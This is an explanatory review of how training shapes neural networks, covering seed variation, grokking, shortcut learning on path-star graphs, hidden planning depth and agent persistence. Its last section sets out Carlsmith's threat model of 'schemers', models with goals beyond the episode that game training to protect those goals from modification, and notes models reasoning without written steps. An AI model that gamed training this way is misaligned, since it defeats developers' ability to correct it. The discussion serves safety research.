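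In every condition, all 50 runs answered ordinary test questions perfectly. All 50 failed to learn the correct rule when a secondary task of copying sentences contained no clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence, but runs strongly favoured that rule when every copied sentence had such a clause. With some mixtures of sentence types, runs that settled on a rule scored either 0% or 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, while others kept switching between rules during training. Models trained on few distinct sentence structures tended to memorise them.

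Model size has a similar effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. No one-layer model could add the 40-digit numbers, even with perfect accuracy on the training lengths. With three or more layers, runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

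Zhao and colleagues then replaced the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 language models with random weights and retrained each model 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training text, some runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored nearly 0% on such questions, while the rest scored at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model consistently scored about 25% or more. The runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so this is a less clear example than the addition experiment of runs reaching different solutions that fit the training data equally well. Retraining from a shared model may also produce less variation than repeating all of pretraining.

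In both studies, runs disagreed most when neither outcome had a large advantage. Drawing solutions at random in proportion to their volume would produce the same pattern. If one solution has 1,000 times the volume of another, nearly every draw returns it, but if it has only twice the volume, a third of the draws return the other. So although the disagreement shows that the result of a run is uncertain, volume could still predict how often each solution appears.

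### The order of the examples

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a result that volume alone cannot explain. Models were trained on addition modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs, or about 300,000 examples. Only the order of the examples differed between runs. With two fixed orders, test accuracy reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 passes through the data. With ordinary shuffling, it was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Guess-and-check would be unaffected by order, since a draw either fits the whole set or doesn't.

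With a fixed order, however, the network learned the same main frequency for every seed and every choice of training examples. The result depended strongly on the order and hardly at all on the starting weights. A single label of "high" or "low" sensitivity may therefore hide which details a training process is sensitive to. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still have no standard way to separate the effects of data order, the optimiser's stored averages and the path through weight space.

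*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether the effects of training history disappear with further training. Pairs of small image networks started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same batches in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The two networks in these pairs still gave different answers to about 3.1% of test images.

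Mutlu also compared their hidden layers using CKA, a similarity measure that is 1 when two layers arrange the same images in the same way, ignoring rotation and overall scale. At the matching points, average similarity was about 0.86. A separate set of five pairs trained together for 50,000 steps and ended at 0.81, so their histories still affected their hidden layers. But the hidden layers held much the same information about the digits. New classifiers trained on them with 500 examples per digit differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

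These runs used no weight decay. That may matter because weight decay can keep changing a network after it fits its training data.

### How weight decay can erase history

In the two-weight model from earlier, gradient descent went from (3, 0) to (3.4, 0.8) and from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Without weight decay, the two trained models stay different. Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, and the distance between the models along the line of solutions then shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With λ = 0.001, the model that started at (3, 0) is near (1.88, 1.56) at t = 1,000, and it eventually comes close to (1, 2) as well.

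Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two phases occur for a broad class of losses when the weight decay λ and the step size are very small. Training first approaches the solution it would have reached without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along the set of solutions towards smaller weights. In deep networks, this set is curved and the drift can stop at different places, so the final solution can still depend on the run's history.

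Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is the clearest case of a late change. Varma, Shah and colleagues explain it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) as a competition between a circuit that memorises the examples and one that computes the general rule. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general one is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

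Suppose the memorising circuit needs a weight norm of 30 to reach a given level of confidence and the general circuit needs 20. Weight decay penalises half the squared norm, so the penalty is 450 for the memorising circuit and 200 for the general one. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though accuracy on the training data is already perfect.

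Efficiency also depends on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, even when a general rule would already cover it. Varma and colleagues predicted a critical size below which memorising is more efficient. To test this, they trained transformers on all the pairs in modular addition until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tested, as they had predicted.

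Ungrokking is strong evidence against path dependence in this setting. The network began with the general solution and saw no new examples, yet it returned to memorising, so the current data affected the outcome more than what the network had already learned.

Near the critical dataset size, the random seed again affected the outcome. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs. At least six ended with partial generalisation, and others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data. The starting weights affect how efficient each circuit is, perhaps by determining which frequencies it uses. Training can favour the general solution overall even though the particular circuit varies from run to run.

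The theory is incomplete because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that another bias of gradient descent also favours the general circuit. They also note that language models contain many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no sharp switch between two distinct groups.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the delay to the optimiser, comparing training to cooling a liquid. The molecules of a liquid can form a crystal if it cools slowly, but if it cools too quickly they get stuck in a disordered glass, which may take a very long time to settle. In this analogy, the training loss is the energy, and optimisers such as Adam reduce it so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising state, where the gradients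 are too small to move it quickly.

The team estimated volumes with the particle simulation that Yang and colleagues had used to study the high-entropy advantage. They studied one-layer transformers on three arithmetic problems modulo 67. For x + y and x² + y, networks that generalised well made up the largest share of the volume at low training loss. The gap between these networks and those AdamW produced early in training was large. For x³ + xy² + y, neither typical sampled networks nor trained ones generalised.

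Zhang and colleagues found no dip in volume between the memorising and general solutions. They conclude that grokking does not require crossing a barrier, contrary to an earlier theory. Their map has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy, so it could miss narrow passages in other directions. Still, it suggests that guess-and-check would usually find the general solution straight away on these tasks, while AdamW reaches it only after memorising the training data.

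The dispute with other theories is mainly about the size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that holding the weight norm constant nearly eliminates grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. This suggests that the delay is the time weight decay takes to bring the norm into a suitable range. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a fixed norm of 30 largely removed the delay, but they also built WanD, an optimiser that adds random motion and has no weight decay. A model trained with WanD on modular addition generalised after about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay. Its weight norm meanwhile rose to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation in this task.

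WanD doesn't refute the efficiency theory, because Varma and colleagues had already allowed for other influences. Volume might also explain ungrokking, since memorising fewer examples should require fewer weights to have precise values. WanD is also sensitive to its settings, and Zhang and colleagues have tested it only on arithmetic. On either account, a static property of the solutions, efficiency or volume, determines where training ends up if it continues long enough. The history of the run determines how long that takes, and engineers may stop training before then.

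### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning changes the comparison because it starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. In the two-weight model, suppose pretraining produces the weights (3, 0), so the model outputs 3 on the input (1, 0). After fine-tuning on the single new example, it outputs 3.4, whereas a model trained on that example from zero outputs 1. The new example doesn't determine the output on (1, 0), so the fine-tuned model stays close to its old answer.

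For a fine-tuned language model, the inductive bias therefore comes largely from pretraining. A fair comparison with guess-and-check would draw weights near the pretrained ones, where a solution that fills most of the original weight space might be rare. Weight decay could in principle remove this bias from pretraining, but it changes the weights slowly and fine-tuning is usually short. McCoy and colleagues, for example, made only three passes through their data.

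Pretraining can also make a model less adaptable, an effect called ossification. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay cites experiments on ossification as evidence of high path dependence. But models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still reach different solutions. The BERT models ended up in separate connected regions of low loss, although researchers had thought that a shared pretrained model kept runs in one. Pretraining probably gave BERT what it needed for both strategies, and the details of fine-tuning affected which one a model used. McCoy and colleagues expect even more variation if pretraining is repeated too.

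### Which properties are stable

Later studies did repeat pretraining and found that average performance is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of Pythia language models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Models of every size began to give non-random answers at about step 1,000, around when induction heads usually form. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. Training on artificial data before pretraining raised these scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

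Individual answers vary more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5 on two science tests. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer about 63% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that training runs can become less alike even as they all improve. They compared the next-word predictions of five Pythia runs at each model size. Up to about step 256, the runs became more similar as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. Afterwards the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions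 of common words and grammatical words such as "the" agreed most, while predictions of rare words ended further apart than at the start.

The middle layers vary most across training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models up to 50 times each and matched every attention head with its most similar counterpart in other runs. In an eight-layer model, average similarity was nearly 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The signals passed between layers were more stable than the heads. Weight decay made the heads considerably more alike across runs, which fits the idea that weight decay removes some effects of a run's history. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) adds that two runs can learn the same features in different coordinates, so comparing their weights directly exaggerates how much the runs differ.

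The larger Pythia and Qwen models varied less between training runs than the smaller ones, but the larger BERT model varied more, and Bali and colleagues found more divergence in the middle layers of deeper models. Reinforcement learning can also add variation. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behavioural dependence. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

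Overall accuracy, the broad stages of learning and predictions in common contexts therefore look stable across runs. Exact weights, middle-layer heads and behaviour on rare or ambiguous inputs are less stable. Planning depth and goal horizon could be stable or unstable. If the training tasks reward a certain amount of planning, most runs should produce models that plan about that much. If models with different goals earn the same reward, their training scores could match as closely as those of the 100 BERT models, and the goals learned in one run would not reliably predict those learned in the next.

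## Shortcuts and planning in trained models

A model trained on a task that requires planning may not learn to plan. Gradient descent may instead find a shortcut that removes most of the loss, and the model may then memorise the cases the shortcut doesn't cover. How far ahead a trained model plans therefore depends on what alternatives to planning the task allows, as well as on how useful planning would be.

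### Search under a fixed budget

A common argument in AI safety is that training will tend to produce models that search, meaning they evaluate several candidate actions and return the best one. A search procedure has a shorter description than a full list of responses, so a simplicity bias should favour it.

The main objection is that description length ignores running time. One very short sorting program shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run for that long. Suppose it can do 50 serial steps of 100 million multiplications each, or 5 billion in total. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, checking every sequence of three moves means evaluating 27,000 positions, which leaves about 185,000 multiplications for each. A network that doesn't search can use all 5 billion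 to judge the current position. Gradient descent may therefore reach a lower loss with a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that map a situation directly to a response.

This objection applies only to comparing candidates, and a system can pursue an outcome without comparing any. A thermostat does so by reacting to the difference between the actual and desired temperature. The objection is also weaker in some tasks, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes, where heuristics have few regularities to exploit and search is efficient compared with the alternatives. A good search also doesn't have to check every sequence, since general heuristics can narrow the candidates and a large problem often splits into smaller ones.

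The fixed budget also applies to every network with the same architecture, whether gradient descent or guess-and-check finds it. It is a reason to expect little search in any model that fits the training data, but not to expect less search in models found by gradient descent than in those found by guess-and-check. Evidence of a difference would have to come from tasks where a planner fits within the budget but gradient descent fails to find it.

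### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. A path-star graph has several separate arms of equal length extending from a central node. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of connections, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

For example, in a graph with the arms 5→8→2→7 and 5→3→9→4, the correct path from 5 to the goal 4 is 5, 3, 9, 4. The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 8 or to 3. A model can choose correctly by working backwards from the goal, since only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and 5 leads to 3.

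Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token (a word or other small unit of text) after being shown the correct tokens that come before it. After seeing 5 and 3, the model can predict 9 by looking up the connection that starts at 3. It can find 4 in the same way. These lookups never use the goal, so Bachmann and Nagarajan call them the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

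Once a model has learned the lookups, the later tokens produce almost no error or gradient. Only the first step remains to be learned, and guessing it among d arms gives an average loss of ln d, or 0.69 with two arms. To do better, the model has to combine a backward step for each connection in the arm, and one wrong step makes the final answer arbitrary. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve the prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps. The planner is thus an indivisible circuit, which small gradient steps tend to miss, as they do with large parities.

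Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, were trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape until they fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, as expected from choosing one of the d arms at random. Up to 500 passes through the data did not help the models that took less compute to train, so the failure was probably not a short delay before grokking. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help either.

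A further test confirmed that the models relied on lookups. The researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step and let the model continue. It nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

The same architectures can solve the task. Even models trained from scratch learned it when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, because each step back from the goal is a simple lookup. They also tried teacherless training, which replaces the revealed part of the answer with uninformative tokens, but this was usually too hard for the models to fit. On some of the easier graphs, however, the models learned to predict the whole path, starting with the nodes nearest the goal and working backwards.

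### Changes that make the planner learnable

Several later methods change what the model has to predict. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained with ordinary next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they received. Predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

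They attribute the benefit to the gradient. For a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest version of the task, they prove that predicting the extra token gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it. With next-token prediction, the signals to the two layers are entangled, and neither layer is useful without the other. The trained model still generates one token at a time, so the benefit comes entirely from training.

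Huang and colleagues also tested a binary tree, where the path branches at every node and lookups no longer reveal the next step. Next-token models began to learn this task as data and model size increased, but multi-token models usually still did better. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, the gain was small, from 60.3% with next-token prediction to 64.9% when predicting seven tokens. On 3-SAT, a logic problem, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

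Predicting more tokens does not always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained to predict their own next internal state solved close to 100% of graphs of every shape tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary training but inserts future subgoals into the data. A model trained this way could generate its own subgoals and use them to solve graphs with two arms of length ten.

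Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the idea that next-token prediction is to blame. He made small path-star graphs learnable with ordinary next-token training in several ways:

- hiding or replacing some of the revealed tokens
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
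- training on certain trees and testing on path-star graphs

Frydenlund argues that all of these changes break the problem into useful parts. If the goal is sometimes only one or two nodes from the centre, a model that can trace back one or two steps has a lower loss than one that guesses, and it can extend the procedure from there. Most of these changes leave the lookup shortcut available, so preventing it isn't necessary. None of his methods scaled well to longer arms or more arms.

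He also questions whether planning is what makes the task hard. In one experiment, the model had to match the first node of each arm with its last node, going through the arms in a fixed order. The model only had to follow chains of connections, without choosing an arm, yet just 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. This result weakens the path-star task as evidence about planning in general, where choosing between alternatives is often the main difficulty. The result matters less for evidence about planning depth, because following a chain internally is the kind of serial computation that deeper planning requires.

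In an *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan agrees that mixed graph sizes should solve the problem and that written reasoning or reinforcement learning can help. He also agrees that total failure depends on arms that don't branch, whereas language branches constantly. The remaining concern is that a model may waste data and computation on shortcuts even if it eventually overcomes them.

### How deep hidden planning goes

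Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the lookups by asking only for the first node. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so it could not learn short arms before long ones. They used a lenient standard, counting a depth as solved if accuracy was reliably above chance for at least one number of arms.

| Model | Conditions | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
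| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Trained at depth 5, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt, no hidden reasoning | 7 |

Making the small transformer deeper or wider did not raise its limit. Large language models handled many arms much better, but fine-tuning added only two steps of depth. Their limit also can't come from what the network can compute, because models trained on five steps could handle six, seven and eight, while models trained directly on those depths never did better than guessing. Weights that allow planning eight steps ahead therefore exist close to the pretrained ones, but training on eight-step problems fails to reach them.

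When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the backward path before answering, it took about 20 updates to learn to solve graphs of depth 20. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 hidden steps from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. Both results suggest that the obstacle is a lack of reward for partial progress.

The limit may be higher for newer models, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing down their steps as pretraining improves their prediction of text.

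### Preparing for later tokens

A transformer trained to predict the next token can also learn to prepare for later ones. Through attention, later positions in a text can use the internal signals computed at earlier positions, so during training, gradients from errors at later positions flow back to the earlier computation.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much the gradients from later positions' losses to earlier positions' computation matter by blocking them. Later positions in the resulting "myopic" model can still read earlier signals, but training never adjusts those signals to help them. If ordinary training produces a better model, the difference suggests "pre-caching", in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later. If there is no difference, the explanation is probably "breadcrumbs", in which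 the signals that help with the current token are enough for later ones too.

The first experiment uses a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x. It usually has to return x, but with probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers instead. A small network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later.

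| Loss after training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Gradients blocked | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Ordinary training solved the task almost completely, while myopic training barely improved on always outputting zero. Simple classifiers also found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first layer. At p = 0.01, the model learned to compute this sine every time, even though the chance that none of the next ten positions needs it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

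The difference was much smaller on text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 for the myopic model, trained with gradients blocked, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The ordinary model also gave up little accuracy on the current token to help later ones. A model trained only to predict the current token, while reading the ordinary model's earlier signals, reached a loss of 3.26, only 0.02 lower.

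Pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. However, the experiments began with models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so they measure the effect of blocking the gradients during further training, not what a large model would learn without those gradients from the start.

Pre-caching is also weaker than planning, because a model can store a useful intermediate result without considering any future action. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests for planning more directly by measuring how much information a model's internal state contains, before it writes a token, about the tokens it will write later. In models trained on an artificial grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. In models trained on long path-finding problems, it extended much further ahead, whether the models were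 trained to predict one token at a time or several. The same training method therefore produced short or long plans depending on the task.

### Look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and verse

Researchers have also found planning in networks that nobody designed to plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, running it without the program's separate search algorithm. In positions with a single best continuation, a simple classifier could use the network's internal signals to predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy.

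Such a classifier shows only that the information is present, so the team also altered the signals. Changes at the destination square of that future move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of immediate move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. The evidence comes from selected tactical positions and doesn't establish that the network compares many alternatives or looks ahead in every position.

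In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent agent that had learned the game from rewards alone. Classifiers could predict from its internal state where it would move and which way it would push the boxes. Writing a different plan into that state changed the agent's behaviour accordingly. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had extra computation before its first move, as expected if it was refining them.

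*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a short plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". The model had chosen a likely final word in advance and adjusted the earlier words to fit. This plan covered only one line of verse, which is much less than a plan for a long task would cover.

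All three tasks plausibly reward partial planning, as noted earlier for chess. A Sokoban agent can avoid some mistakes by planning how to move a single box, and a language model can predict the middle of a line slightly better if it has a rough idea of the rhyme. In the path-star task with a fixed arm length, partial planning does not improve performance.

### Training length and persistence

Agents need persistence to work on long tasks, but they don't necessarily need to plan far ahead. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied how the length of training examples affects this persistence in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model running commands, editing files and fixing errors in a computer terminal. Each condition used the same examples, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens.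 They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in a standard benchmark.

| Training length in tokens | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

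Models trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early. Lengthening the examples to 12,000 tokens produced more successes and recoveries, but the last increase did almost nothing except make runs longer. The average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of interaction, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence.

Recoveries rose roughly in line with successes overall, making up 78% of successes at 4,000 tokens and 75% at 16,000. Longer examples seem to have made the agents more capable in general, without making recovery a larger part of how they succeed.

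Changing the training also raised the plateau at 16,000 tokens. When the researchers trained first on short examples and then only on the long continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. Using half of the long examples gave 122. The researchers suggest that late stages of a task vary so much between examples that models learn them poorly from a limited dataset.

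Persistence can also come from reacting to new information. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use websites in *Thinking vs. Doing*. Asking an agent to check again after it declared a task finished raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Spending similar computation on longer reasoning before each action gained less than 3%. They then trained agents using reinforcement learning, gradually raising the limit on the number of actions. The agents learned to backtrack and start new searches on complex tasks while still taking direct routes on simple ones. Much of the benefit of acting for longer came from seeing more pages, which provided information that planning alone could not.

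Training towards distant goals can even make an agent more reactive. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn from recordings. A standard method takes an action from a recording, labels a later state as the goal, and trains the robot to choose that action when given that goal. The further away the goal is, the less information it gives about the action. Suppose a robot can move three objects in any order. The state after the first move shows which object the robot moved, but the final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the first move.

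Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the information a future state gives about the current action cannot increase with distance. Consistent with this, their trained networks' actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state as training goals became more distant. Networks trained purely by imitation also became much worse at reaching nearby goals, even when an ideal planner supplied those goals at a fixed distance. Networks trained by reinforcement learning were more robust, since estimates of future reward can indicate which action is better. A longer training horizon therefore doesn't guarantee deeper planning, especially when an agent learns by imitation.

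### When training finds a planner

Across these studies, gradient descent produced models that plan when planning only a few steps ahead already lowered the loss, or when training supplied the intermediate steps. Examples of varying difficulty, extra prediction targets and written reasoning all helped by creating one of these conditions. Gradient descent produced models that rely on shortcuts when the shortcuts removed most of the loss and a partial plan did not reduce the rest. Neither the architecture nor the number of steps in the task was enough to predict which kind of model resulted.

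None of these studies sampled random compliant models, so none directly tests whether gradient descent produces less planning than guess-and-check. The path-star task is probably the best candidate for such a difference, but whether it shows one depends on the training set. With an unlimited supply of new graphs, a model that has learned only the lookups still gets the first step right only by chance, so it does not fit the data and guess-and-check would reject it. In that case, gradient descent has failed to find any compliant model, so the failure does not show a preference for short-sighted ones.

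With 200,000 fixed graphs, a model can fit the data by combining lookups with memorised first steps. If each graph has two arms and the model's untrained guesses on different graphs are roughly independent, memorising the correct first steps takes about 200,000 bits. A planner repeats one simple operation backwards from the goal and may need fewer bits. If so, planners would fill more of the parameter space that fits the data than memorisers do, and guess-and-check would usually find a planner even though gradient descent found a memoriser. Nobody has measured either volume, and the comparison could differ for chess or language, where training can build up planning in useful steps.

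## How far ahead the goals of trained models reach

The claim about goal horizon is that, among models that fit the training data, gradient descent selects ones with goals beyond the end of the episode less often than guess-and-check does. This comparison doesn't establish how common such goals are. The claim would be true if 10% of trained models and 50% of those found by guess-and-check had them, and false if the figures were 1% and 0.1%, even though trained models would have such goals ten times as often in the first case.

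*Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of Carlsmith's report, treats a goal as beyond-episode if it extends past the time horizon to which the gradients are directly and causally sensitive. An episode can be only part of a conversation. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out, if developers separately reward a model for checking its earlier work, the check is its own episode. A within-episode goal doesn't have to mention time, so a model that cares whether its answer is honest, but not what the answer leads to, has one.

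### How a far goal can fit the training data

A goal that extends beyond the episode can fit the training data by accident. Suppose developers train an agent to collect gold coins, and no episode lets it give up coins now to get more after the episode ends. As Carlsmith points out, an agent whose goal is to get coins over all time may then perform just as well as one whose goal is to get coins in the current episode.

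If such trades do occur, a model with a long-term goal has to do what training rewards. This requires situational awareness, meaning the model knows it is in training and roughly how training works. It may then calculate that high reward now will protect its goal from modification and give it more influence later. Carlsmith calls this behaviour training-gaming, and calls a model that does it for these reasons a schemer.

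A model whose long-term goal leads it to sacrifice reward does not fit the training data. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century, and training penalises that choice. Carlsmith considers this the most salient reason to expect goals that stay within the episode. But it isn't evidence that gradient descent and a random draw would produce different goal horizons, because guess-and-check would reject the letter-writing model too. Any such difference has to come from how gradient descent chooses among models that all earn high reward.

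### What small steps change

Unlike guess-and-check, gradient descent passes through immature models before it reaches a finished one. Early in training, the coin collector may lack situational awareness, meaning it doesn't recognize that it is in training. If developers then offer to trade it more coins after the episode for coins now, an agent whose goal is coins over all time will accept and lose reward, and gradient descent will change its goal. The same agent with situational awareness might refuse the trade to protect its goal. Guess-and-check can draw an agent that already has both the long-term goal and situational awareness, so the agent never goes through an earlier stage in which training could change that goal.

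This is probably the best reason to think that gradient descent shortens goal horizons relative to a random draw, but it depends on developers offering the right trades at the right time. Carlsmith notes that developers may not think of every far goal that correlates with reward, and may not know when situational awareness begins. A model pretrained on text may be close to situational awareness from the start. Far goals can also form later, for example when a capable model reflects on a mix of learned impulses and forms overall goals from them.

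Another obstacle is that the gradient reflects only the effects of tiny changes. For example, a model might understand training but want only to satisfy its curiosity in the current episode, and so earn less than the maximum reward. Making it a schemer would raise its reward. But extending its horizon from one hour to two gives it no reason to game training if it can't escape modification within two hours. The benefit appears only once the horizon is long enough and the model can reason from its goal to good behaviour in training. Such a schemer resembles the indivisible circuits that stepwise search tends to miss.

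Carlsmith compares a model with short-term goals to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny change to the man's synapses seems unlikely to turn him into someone who plans for the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't regard this objection as decisive, because intuitions about what small steps can't achieve have been wrong before, as with the evolution of eyes. A single long-term drive among many could also be enough to make the model start gaming training, and gradient descent could then strengthen that drive gradually because each increase raises reward.

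Training may also erode a long-term goal after it has formed. A schemer needs circuitry that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its real goal. Redwood Research suggests that if training never includes cases where seeking reward doesn't serve that goal, this circuitry may atrophy, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Weight decay could have this effect. Drawing a model at random from those that fit the training data involves no such erosion, although a circuit that needs particular weights reduces a solution's volume whether or not the model uses it.

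### Reasons to expect longer horizons

Goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model that learns the goal of getting a maths problem solved may still have that goal after its five minutes have passed, and Carlsmith argues that adding a time limit to the goal would take extra work. A model could also learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps, but these don't correspond to a fixed amount of calendar time, since training can pause and users can take hours to reply. Carlsmith also doubts that a short limit such as "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than a longer one such as "a month".

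Developers also want long-term results, so they could train a model on month-long episodes. This would still put no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the month ends. But Carlsmith thinks such a model would get used to reasoning about distant consequences, which would make it somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

For a goal such as a company's profit over the next year, developers don't have time to run many full-length episodes. They could instead reward actions that look likely to raise profits later. If their judgement is good enough, a model that wants the profits themselves may earn as much reward as one that only wants a good assessment. Even ordinary safety training is meant to affect what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith observes that a lab wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off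 for ten years.

Long-term results don't always require a model with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines a person who can't work out how to earn a billion dollars legally within a year but can recognise good next steps. A model whose only goal is immediate approval could propose those steps one after another, because proposing steps that lead to the money would be its best way to earn approval. This works only if the person can tell good proposals from merely persuasive ones.

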